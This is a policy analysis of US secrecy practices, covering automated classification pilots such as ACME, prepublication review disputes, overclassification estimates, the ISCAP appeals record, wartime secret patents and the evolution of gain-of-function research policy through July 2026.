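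ISOO's *Responsible Use of Classified National Security Information and Controlled Unclassified Information* (March 2026) set rules for using AI with secret material. Staff may not enter classified information into a system that connects to the internet or to anything else outside approved networks. The notice protects information entered into AI systems but sets no standard for how accurately those systems must classify.

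The most ambitious project is the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which began in the Air Force. On 28 August 2026 the Air Force asked companies for ideas and gave them a week to reply, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. In the notice, it blamed the manual process for outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification, and mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. On 5 October Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a small trial within six months, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. By 24 November the department was rolling out the system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

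If the trial succeeds, Feinberg's memo says, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That could mean a database of officials' rulings, which would be a better version of the guides, or software that makes the rulings itself. The executive order gives original authority only to officials, so an official would at least have to adopt the software's ruling. The value of that approval would depend on how many rulings arrived each day and whether the official had time to question them.

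Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification, and that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he warned that the software could make mistakes faster, and that quicker declassification could give adversaries more fragments to combine. A central system could check for such combinations better than scattered reviewers, because it could compare a new document with everything the department has already released. The Air Force's public request, as IC News describes it, is for software to manage guidance and speed up sharing, and does not mention checking for combinations.

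## Do reviewers agree with one another?

Software trained on past decisions inherits any disagreements among the people who made them. The NSABB split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper, but that was a single manuscript. The best record of disagreement comes from prepublication review, which requires former intelligence and military staff to submit their writing to the government before they publish it. It covers thousands of manuscripts a year, and several agencies sometimes read the same book.

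### The duty to submit

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He resigned in 1976 and the next year published a book about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that he had broken a duty of trust and awarded his profits to the government. According to the free-speech group FIRE's summary of the case, the material was unclassified, so his offence was skipping the review.

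The justices called the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting secrets, but they did so in a footnote, without hearing oral argument. Kaufman, Ramirez and colleagues (2020), in *Brief for Appellants*, point out that Snepp had submitted nothing for review, so the Court had no reason to consider how long reviewers could take or what they could cut. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director who had testified that the book did serious damage, later told Congress that reviews by the CIA and the NSA were "susceptible to abuse".

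Judge Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, compares the process to a funnel. Agencies ask for a broad range of writing and remove only the small part they consider sensitive. The CIA wants to see anything that touches on its work, including fiction, but a CIA regulation exempts unrelated subjects such as cooking and stamp collecting. The staff of its Publications Review Board send a manuscript to officers from the parts of the agency whose information it may contain, and to other agencies if it may contain theirs. The author then receives a list of cuts and can appeal within the agency and then in court.

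Two agencies can each follow their own rules correctly and still make different cuts to a former employee's manuscript. The CIA may remove only classified information. The Defense Department may also remove unclassified details that could expose a secret when combined.

The CIA's review workload has grown, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019) filed by five former officials who sued over the system. The agency received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, and the pages it reviewed each year rose from about 1,000 in the mid-1970s to 150,000 in 2014. Only about 3,400 of the 2015 submissions were manuscripts. Many others were probably short, since the CIA's *Publications Review Board* asks former staff to send no more than two résumés or similar items a year.

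In 1983 the chairman of the CIA's Publications Review Board testified that the average review took 13 days. A later draft report by the CIA's inspector general projected that reviewing a book would take more than a year. The CIA's target is 30 days. The CIA set up a full-time board in 2007, according to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*, but the backlog grew.

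### *Operation Dark Heart*

Anthony Shaffer, an Army Reserve officer who had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wrote *Operation Dark Heart*, a memoir of his service in Afghanistan. The Army Reserve cleared it with modest changes. Several months later, in 2010, the DIA obtained a copy, showed it to the NSA and other agencies, and objected to hundreds of passages. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, the Pentagon spent nearly $50,000 to buy and destroy the first printing of 10,000 copies. It then allowed a second printing with 433 passages blacked out.

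Federal News Network's *Secrets in plain sight in censored book’s reprint* reports that by then the publisher had sent out as many as 100 uncensored advance copies, one of which sold on eBay for more than $2,000. Anyone with both versions could see what the government had removed. One cut hid the location of a CIA training facility, which an intelligence agency might reasonably want to conceal. According to the complaint, others hid the name of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and the fact that "sig int" means signals intelligence.

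The reprint's black bars also marked the position of each sensitive fact, which had been one detail among thousands in the first printing. Because advance copies were in circulation, a foreign intelligence service may have learned more from the two versions together than it would have from the original alone. Judge Warren had caused a similar problem in 1979 when he vouched for the accuracy of the hydrogen bomb article.

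The Pentagon later reviewed the book again and decided that many of the cuts were no longer necessary (Aftergood, 2013, *Pentagon Relaxes Censorship of Afghan War Memoir*). A year later a judge's order referred to 233 passages that remained classified (Federation of American Scientists, 2014), which suggests the government had declassified about 200 of the original 433, or 46%. In April 2015 a federal court upheld the classification of most of the remaining passages (Federation of American Scientists, *Anthony Shaffer v. Defense Intelligence Agency, et al*).

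Judges usually defer to agencies about what is secret, so the 2015 ruling is only moderate evidence that those passages were dangerous. If the ruling was right, both reviewers made serious mistakes, the Army Reserve by clearing a book that contained many real secrets and the DIA by insisting on many cuts that the government later abandoned. Some of the abandoned cuts, though, may have made sense in 2010 and become unnecessary as the information aged.

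### *The Black Banners*

The FBI cleared *The Black Banners*, a memoir by its former agent Ali Soufan, but the CIA demanded cuts, and the book came out in 2011 with passages blacked out. Soufan interrogated al-Qaeda suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and has long argued that he learned far more by building rapport with them than the CIA did by waterboarding them. InsideHook quotes a remark that the redactions seemed "a bit futile" because readers could supply the missing words from the context.

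The film-maker Alex Gibney and the journalist Raymond Bonner later sued. The CIA then reviewed its redactions and concluded it could declassify much of what it had removed. A new edition in September 2020 restored details of the interrogations, according to NPR's *For Ex-FBI Interrogator Ali Soufan, 9/11 Still Frames His Life* (2020).

The CIA may have seen risks to its sources that the FBI could not. It also had more to lose, because the book attacked its methods. Greenwald (2022), reviewing *The Black Banners (Declassified)* for the National Defense University, judges that Soufan demolishes the case for the CIA's harsh interrogations. We cannot tell from the cuts alone whether reviewers were protecting sources or the agency's reputation, and some real secrets could have expired in nine years. But the delay kept a well-placed critic's evidence out of the public debate about torture when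 it was most active.

### One office, different answers

The CIA's board has also made inconsistent decisions about the same text. For *The “Right to Write” in the Information Age*, an article in the agency's own journal, Rebecca H. (2016) interviewed three published authors who had resubmitted passages the board had already cleared. The board cut some of those passages the second time, and sometimes kept the cuts even after seeing the text in its earlier published form.

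The board's strictness also varied with the CIA director. It allowed very little under Porter Goss, while George Tenet, Michael Hayden and Leon Panetta favoured much looser rules. In 2012 a former officer, Henry Crumpton, published a detailed account of the Predator drone programme with the board's approval, although the CIA would neither confirm nor deny its involvement until about 2014.

Inspectors blamed part of the problem on poor records. In 1981 board members told the CIA's inspector general that they had trouble keeping track of what was already public. In 2009 the inspector general found that the board still had no searchable database of the manuscripts it had cleared. The board kept detailed files but had struggled to make them searchable.

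A recent dispute may be another example. In July 2026 the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters reported that the CIA had told Zachary Young, a Navy veteran, to delete his entire manuscript about his defamation case against CNN (Fondacaro, *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript for Book Detailing of CNN*, 2026). Later that month the site reported that the agency had sent him contradictory letters (Fondacaro, *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book*, 2026). Both reports come from one partisan outlet, so they are weak evidence about how the agency reached its decision.

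Authors who contest cuts often win back much of their text. In the 1970s the CIA made more than 300 cuts to a 578-page manuscript by Victor Marchetti, a former officer. He contested many of them in court, and 168 remained after the legal negotiations. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), appealed cuts to his history of the CIA and eventually published about 80% of what reviewers had removed.

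These shares do not give an error rate for prepublication review, because authors tend to contest the cuts they consider weakest and most submissions never lead to a public dispute. Authors who don't dispute a cut may still disagree with it. Timothy Edgar, another former ODNI official, accepted cuts he thought were wrong because he did not want to delay his book or annoy people who would review his next one. To measure how often reviewers disagree, an agency could have two of them independently review the same random sample of manuscripts.

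### *Edgar v. Haines*

Edgar and Immerman were among the five former officials who sued in April 2019, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute. They asked the courts to strike down the review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the ODNI.

Authors complained first about delay. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst and a critic of the agency, waited 11 months for a decision on one book. Another author, Michael Richter, waited more than seven months for the Defense Department to decide an appeal about a single sentence. The agencies set target dates but no binding deadlines.

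The plaintiffs also argued that the standards were so vague that reviewers could cut almost anything. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator, had to make 113 cuts to a book about the interrogation of prisoners, some of which removed material from unclassified congressional reports. Fallon believed that reviewers wanted to spare the CIA embarrassment.

The plaintiffs' third complaint was favouritism. Critics of the CIA's interrogations said reviewers had cut their books heavily while letting former officials who defended the programme publish similar information. In 2012 the CIA began an internal investigation into whether its reviewers were suppressing criticism, but it had not released the findings when the plaintiffs sued.

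The House and Senate intelligence committees had already asked for changes in 2017, when they told the director of national intelligence to write a common policy within 180 days of that year's intelligence act. The policy was to provide "timely, reasoned, and impartial decisions" and a prompt appeal. According to the complaint, no policy had appeared 23 months later.

The government replied that the plaintiffs had no reasonable cause to censor themselves and that authors could challenge particular decisions in court. A district court found that the plaintiffs could sue but dismissed their case in April 2020, and the appeals court agreed in June 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

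Niemeyer gave a good reason for sometimes cutting information that is already public. A reporter can only say that something is probably true, but a former official who repeats it may confirm it. This could justify removing a leaked detail about a secret programme, but it would hardly justify removing the meaning of "sig int".

His answer on vagueness is less convincing. He wrote that most of the standards are "binary", since information either is classified or is not. Classification status is binary, but a reviewer has to decide whether a sentence in a memoir reveals classified information. The Army Reserve and the DIA both applied that standard to Shaffer's book, and they disagreed about hundreds of passages.

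The courts also did not decide whether the reviewers had shown favouritism. The plaintiffs had challenged the rules as a whole, and the judges ruled before anyone had tested the allegations with evidence. The decision therefore shows that the system is lawful but gives little evidence of how consistent it is.

### What one automated reviewer would change

A single automated reviewer would end the visible conflicts, because every office would receive the same answer. The number of mistakes it would prevent depends on why the human reviewers disagreed.

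Automated review could help most where reviewers knew different things. The Army Reserve may not have known what the DIA and the NSA considered secret, and the CIA's board could not easily search its own past approvals. Software with access to every agency's rulings and all previously cleared text could fix much of this. It would still miss a danger that nobody had recorded, such as a risk to an informant that only a few officers knew about. If it replaced the second agency's review, the manuscript might not reach anyone with that knowledge in time.

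Software could remove differences in risk tolerance between reviewers, so that two authors who submitted the same passage on the same day would get the same result. But someone would have to choose how cautious the software should be, and a new director could change that setting, just as refusals change when AI companies replace their models.

Vague standards are harder to fix. If a rule does not say whether a former official may repeat a leaked fact, software might give the same answer every time, which would make the rule look clear even if that answer were wrong. When human reviewers disagree, the disagreement at least shows that someone should look again.

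Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 10% of passages, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 18% of the passages, which a third person can then examine, and both will be wrong about only 1%. If a single program with the same error rate replaces them, it will misjudge 10% with no disagreement to reveal the mistakes. Running a second copy of the program would not help if it made the same mistakes. Real reviewers' errors overlap too, especially when they share training or an employer, so a second person helps less than this example suggests.

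An interest in avoiding embarrassment would be the easiest cause to hide. A program has no career to protect, but past decisions, or instructions written by the agency under criticism, could still lead it to cut criticism. It might then look impartial because it treated every critic equally harshly. Soufan could at least point to the FBI's decision to clear his book, but an author with only one reviewer would have no second opinion to cite.

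## How much is withheld needlessly, and what does it cost?

When two reviewers disagree about a passage, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Counting needless withholding directly would require knowing what harm each secret would have done if released. Nobody can know that for millions of documents, so estimates rest on officials' opinions, inspectors' audits and an appeals panel's rulings.

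### Opinions and audits

Several of the opinions come from one congressional hearing in August 2004. Christopher Shays, the Republican chairman, asked each witness whether the share of secrets that should not be secret was closer to 10% or 90%. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, first said she did not know. When Shays pressed her, she replied, "How about if I say 50/50?", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Too Many Secrets* (2005).

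William Leonard, ISOO's director at the time, put the share above half. He had a better basis for his estimate because he was executive secretary of the appeals panel, and he thought even the documents the panel voted to keep secret were overclassified. But he applied a stricter test than the law does. He said that although much of this material might meet the legal criteria, keeping it secret did more harm than good.

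William Crowell, who had taken part in an earlier commission on government secrecy, estimated that agencies initially classified about 10% too much information on weapons technology and about 20% too much on intelligence sources and methods. He thought they then kept both secret long after the reason for secrecy had gone. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists declined to give an estimate, because his own access to secrets was "very limited and entirely unauthorized".

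Other estimates are higher. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, according to testimony from the National Security Archive. In 2023, a Senate committee heard that 50% to 90% of classified material could safely be made public (*Senate Hearing 118-57*).

These figures are weak evidence of the true rate. Shays supplied the range, the witnesses answered on the spot, and some counted only secrets that were never justified while others also counted secrets whose justification had expired. The answers are better evidence that people inside the system thought the problem was large. Haave's answer counts for more than a critic's would because she was describing her own department.

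Audits mostly measure things other than needless secrecy. ISOO's inspectors check whether a document's secrecy level is too high or too low, but the 34% error rate they found for fiscal 2024 also counts clerical mistakes. Four of the five agencies they visited mainly used secrets that other agencies had created. An inspector who compares a document with its classification guide will also approve a needless secret if the guide is too broad.

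### The appeals panel

The best figures come from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995. Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the director of national intelligence and the national security adviser. The CIA can vote when the panel discusses CIA information.

Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document for release. The requester can go to the panel if the agency refuses both the request and an appeal, or if it has not answered a request within a year or an appeal within 180 days. The panel's staff collect the documents, and representatives of the member agencies consult specialists and check what the government has already released. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) explains that the members then decide by majority, so the agency that owns a secret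 cannot block its release alone. The head of that agency has 60 days to appeal to the president.

The table combines figures from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) with ISOO's for fiscal 2024.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
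| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

From 1996 to 2019 the panel released 75% of the documents it considered, in whole or in part. In fiscal 2024 it released in full a file on American involvement in Laos in 1961. The government had kept every page secret for more than 60 years.

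A few historians choose most of the cases, so the 75% figure does not apply to classified documents in general. Three people had filed 820 of the 1,195 appeals pending in 2024, including 424 by Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). Success also varies with the requester. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel released at least part of 93% of the documents requested by the historian Peter Pesavento, but 69% of those requested by William Burr of the National Security Archive.

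Appeals routinely take more than a decade, and many of the documents are already old when someone requests them. A release may therefore mean that a secret has expired, not that the official was wrong to classify it. Calling the figure a reversal rate is also slightly misleading. According to LLRX, agencies rarely answer within a year. Many requests can therefore reach the panel before the agency has decided whether to release anything.

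The panel's membership creates a bias in the other direction, because most members represent departments that classify information themselves. Leonard thought they were too cautious. Overall, though, the selection of cases probably makes needless secrecy look more common than it is. The panel's record is good evidence that agencies keep many historical documents secret for too long, but weak evidence about newly classified documents. The panel ruled on 3,168 documents in 23 years, while officials classified more than 14 million in 2003 alone.

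A random sample of all the documents classified in a given year would be much more informative. With a sample of 400, the panel could estimate the share it would release to within about five percentage points, but judging that many documents would take 12 years at its 2024 pace.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Even a reliable rate would not measure the damage needless secrecy does, and the most careful evidence on that damage comes from patents. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors had no right of appeal and faced up to two years in prison if they broke an order. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders, except those on nuclear energy.

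Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. He traced 6,353 secret applications that later became patents and counted how often later patents cited them, as a sign that other inventors had built on their ideas. He could not simply compare them with ordinary patents, because reviewers had selected important inventions. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

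Gross looked at how long each patent had been secret. An invention from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others in the same field and filing year, then checked whether the gap varied by year. If secrecy did no damage, the gap should have been about the same throughout the war.

By contrast, among inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after allowing for field and year. Gross found no such pattern among patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but did not make secret, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The missing citations would have come mainly from patents filed three or four years later. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-up work, but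 they did not forget the ideas permanently.

Gross found no detectable loss for the research office's contractors. Controlled access may have protected them, since they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. But the government was also their customer, which could have kept their research going anyway.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. A company whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a company with almost no secret applications there, allowing for their pre-war records. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms. Some of these companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents. The chemical manufacturer Du Pont used almost no terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared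 with about 10% of new chemical terms from other patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles in other patents and millions of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from other patents, but use of the words from secret patents jumped when the orders ended. This is reasonable evidence that little leaked into print, but it doesn't show what foreign governments learned, because spies would not have published stolen designs.

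The study measures the losses from all secrecy, including secrecy that was justified. Hiding an invention might have been worth a few lost years of civilian research if the invention would have helped Germany, but not otherwise. Gross could not say how many inventions were in each group, or how much the country as a whole lost, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

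Gross cites similar evidence from studies of ordinary patents, in which faster publication or easier access increased local patenting, citations or licensing. A wartime order stopped inventors from sharing their work in any way, not only through patents, which matters because some legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from reading patents.

### Costs to security

Excess secrecy can also make a country less safe. The 9/11 Commission concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification and that agencies' incentives discouraged them from sharing information, according to a passage Shays read at the 2004 hearing. This finding about how the agencies worked does not show that releasing any particular overclassified document would have stopped the attacks.

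Shays described a more direct harm. In 1991 he learned of a classified inspector general's study that found about 40% of the military's chemical protection masks leaked. The Army disputed the result for six years, and Shays could not warn anyone. There was a reason for the secrecy, since an enemy with chemical weapons would have wanted to know about the leaks, but it also kept the warning from the troops who wore the masks. This is one politician's recollection, though he said the study had proved mostly accurate.

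Another argument is that excess secrecy weakens respect for real secrets. In a report quoted at the same hearing, ISOO warned that leaving harmless information in the system exposed all classified information to "needless increased risk". Shays gave examples of classified trivia, including a former dictator's taste in cocktails and a joke about a plot against Santa Claus. People who often see "Secret" on such material have less reason to take the word seriously on a document that matters. The argument is plausible, but the witnesses supported it only with examples and gave no data showing that people handle secrets more carelessly where overclassification is worse.

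Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, repeated her concern about overclassification to senators in 2022, according to Unredacted's *DNI Haines Reiterates that Overclassification is a National Security Threat* (2022). In November 2025, members of the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

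The board has also been trying to get some of the 9/11 commission's own records released. They include a 7,000-word summary of what presidents' daily briefings had reported about al-Qaeda, and 17 interviews with the president, the vice president and others. The commission wanted the government to release its records as fully as possible. The board's blog post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026) shows that it was still asking for their release in September 2026, days before the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

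### Why officials choose secrecy

Goitein (2023) of the Brennan Center for Justice testified to the Senate that officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect information that later proves sensitive, but that nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. Officials therefore protect themselves best by marking a document secret even if the chance of harm is tiny. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but Leonard said in 2004 that he was seeing a growing number of clear violations of the rules.

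The wartime Patent Office's procedure also favored secrecy. A reviewer from any of four agencies could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the orders in place.

At the 2004 hearing, Aftergood suggested placing people throughout the government whose only job would be to look for overclassification. Leonard wanted deadlines for the appeals panel, with consequences if it missed them. Aftergood's proposal would do more to change the incentives, because a classifier could expect a challenge within months, while a document's author might have retired before the appeals panel saw it.

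### When caution is worth the cost

The argument for caution is that one missed hazard can do more harm than many needless secrets. After President Trump said in 2026 that an official could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned that careless releases could expose ways of breaking into computers, damage relations with other countries and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*).

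This defence can hold even at the highest estimates of overclassification. Suppose McDaniel was right that only one secret in ten is legitimate. If releasing that one would do more than nine times as much harm as keeping one harmless document secret, then keeping all ten secret is still better than releasing them all. So a high rate of needless secrecy does not by itself prove that officials are too cautious.

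But if a reviewer can easily identify five of the ten as clearly harmless, releasing those five is better than withholding all ten. The appeals panel's many partial releases show that reviewers can often separate out the harmless parts of even a disputed document. Withholding everything is easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and nobody can yet tell which items are dangerous.

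Outsiders can also underestimate the danger of disclosure. Shays thought it absurd that the government would not tell the public the details of a suspected hijacking plot in December 2003, since the terrorists already knew their own plans. Leonard, who did not know the specifics, replied that the details might have revealed how the government found out about the plot, which the terrorists may not have known.

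The defence fails if the information is already public, because withholding it then prevents little or no harm. It is also much weaker if withholding could cause deaths, as it could have with the leaking masks, because a reviewer then has to compare two serious dangers.

The case for withholding information also usually weakens with time. The risk of revealing an attack plan the day before the attack does not justify keeping the plan secret for the next 25 years. Haave told the hearing that most information about military operations soon loses its value to an enemy, so officials could declassify much of it once an operation was over.

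## Should hazards be listed in advance or judged case by case?

Reviewers can release harmless items only if they can tell them from dangerous ones, and examining every case closely takes a lot of work. Officials can reduce that work by listing hazards in advance and letting everything else through, or they can accept it and have someone judge each case. Since 2012, American policy on pathogen research has moved from a list of named germs towards judging each project by what it might lead to.

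### Fifteen agents and seven effects

In March 2012, the same month the NSABB reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers, the government told its agencies to check the biology research they funded against two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including plague, smallpox, Ebola, botulinum toxin and highly pathogenic bird flu. The other described seven effects an experiment might have, such as making an agent spread more easily or infect new hosts. If a project matched both lists, reviewers decided whether it was dual-use research of concern (DURC). If it was, the researchers needed a plan to reduce the risk. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for much of this checking.

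Checking the list of agents first kept the work manageable. Anyone who can read a grant application can check whether it mentions plague, but predicting an experiment's effects takes a biologist, and predicting misuse is harder still. NIH officials said the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The hard questions therefore arose for only a few hundred projects a year.

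Fouchier's H5N1 project would have gone to individual review, because his virus was on the agent list and he was trying to make it spread between mammals. Reviewers might still have approved it, since the NIH had made such work a priority, but they would have had to consider misuse before the virus existed. Kawaoka's project was less clear-cut. He used a milder flu virus with one altered H5N1 gene, so even with the list, someone would have had to decide whether the hybrid still counted as highly pathogenic bird flu.

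In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added criteria for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. One was that natural evolution could produce the virus. This followed from the main argument for the research, because a list of mutations is a useful warning only if they might appear in the wild. But officials had to apply the rule before an experiment began, when nobody could be sure what nature could produce, and the H5N1 experiments were partly meant to find that out. The rule also did little to limit the danger, since a virus that could evolve naturally may be just as harmful as one that could not.

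### What the list left out

The funding pause of October 2014 covered some experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, although neither coronavirus was among the 15 agents. A policy issued in 2017 tried to close such gaps by describing dangerous pathogens instead of naming them. If researchers expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, the funding agency had to send the proposal to its parent department for further review.

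GAO found that the NIH had referred only four projects between 2018 and July 2025. Researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Perhaps few scientists proposed dangerous experiments, or officials interpreted the description too narrowly. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS standardise the terms used to identify these proposals, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

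A working group of the biosecurity board supported the second explanation. It found the definitions "too narrow" because they overemphasized pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent (NSABB, 2023). A pathogen can be very dangerous without being both. For example, a virus that kills only 1% of the people it infects would still cause a million deaths if it infected 100 million.

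Lists of named agents have remained important because it is easier to attach penalties to them. It is much easier for an inspector to establish that a freezer contains a listed organism than that a scientist should have foreseen a dangerous result. The United States has no general law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer listed agents and toxins.

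A legal list can lag behind events. Regulators added some laboratory-made hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19 to the select agent list only in November 2021, almost two years after the pandemic began.

In May 2024 the government issued a policy that combined listing hazards in advance with judging them case by case. West and Bohn (2025) describe its two categories of risky research in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. One covered certain experiments on a much longer list of agents. The other covered experiments that might enhance a pathogen's pandemic potential, whether or not the pathogen was on a list. Institutions had a year to prepare, but on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement arrived more than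 ten months late, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

### The projects paused in 2025

Trump's order also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and much of it is harmless. The order defined this research as dangerous if it aimed for or achieved any of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long campaigned against such work, called the order a "major step", but other critics were disappointed that it did not ban the funding immediately (Reason, 2025).

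To comply, the NIH's leaders asked its infectious-disease institute which projects might fit the definition. Staff there drew up a list, then removed the projects they didn't consider dangerous. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment". Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list, and the NIH paused the projects on it.

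The NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for such research. In his letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The tuberculosis bacterium was not one of the 15 agents in the 2012 policy. Tuberculosis research probably featured so heavily in 2025 because resistance to treatment was one of the seven outcomes, and scientists who study why tuberculosis drugs fail often work with resistant strains. The disease kills more than a million people a year, so delaying this research could do serious harm.

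The episode shows how much a broad category can include when nobody is allowed to judge individual cases. Memoli could argue for pausing every doubtful project until qualified reviewers had examined it. That would be reasonable for a few weeks, but those reviewers did not yet exist, and the pause lasted well over a year.

### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach." It covers any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Agencies may no longer fund an experiment on one of these agents if it meets two conditions. The experiment must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

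- increasing the agent's harmful effects, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules
- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
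- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of agricultural trade. Under the definition, these consequences "could include an information hazard", so reviewers can count harm from someone else using the result.

If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, the agency can fund it once the new national review body has considered it. Review is required if relevant experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it is technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no percentages for a "non-trivial" or a "substantial" risk, although the difference determines whether a project is reviewed or banned.

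The table applies the 2012 and 2026 policies to four kinds of research, assuming that the US government had funded all of them.

| Research | 2012 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier's H5N1 virus | Individual review: the virus and the effects were both listed | Probably banned: he sought to make a deadly virus spread more easily |
| The 2001 mousepox experiment | No review: mousepox was not on the agent list | Weakening a vaccine is on the list of outcomes; the decision depends on how reviewers weigh the risk that someone copies the change in smallpox |
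| Making drug-resistant tuberculosis strains | No review: tuberculosis was not on the agent list | Resistance is on the list of outcomes; the decision depends on whether a strain could do widespread harm |
| Sequencing the type H botulinum toxin | Probably no review: the toxin was listed, but the team did not alter it | Probably not covered, for the same reason |

The new policy handles the mousepox case better because it requires researchers to keep reassessing their work. The Australian team had not set out to defeat a vaccine, so a review of their initial plans could have missed the danger. But both policies are designed to catch experiments that change an agent, so a dangerous discovery in a hospital sample could escape review under either.

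The ban also leaves some room to weigh benefits. A footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm. The footnote does not mention better surveillance, which the NSABB's majority saw as the main benefit of the H5N1 papers.

The policy is unclear about how researchers can make a doubtful project acceptable. Agencies may fund potentially dangerous research after review, and researchers must submit a plan to reduce the risk. But according to the definitions section, this plan is not a way to allow "potential" dangerous research to go ahead. This probably means researchers must change the experiment until it is no longer dangerous, but a committee that read the sentence literally could reject every potentially dangerous project.

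### Penalties and exemptions

Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The ban on federal funding, which can last up to five years, can apply to their institution as well as to them. Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, in terms taken from the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money through false statements.

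Since the policy does not penalise excess caution, researchers may declare anything they are unsure about, and the review body would then spend much of its time on harmless work.

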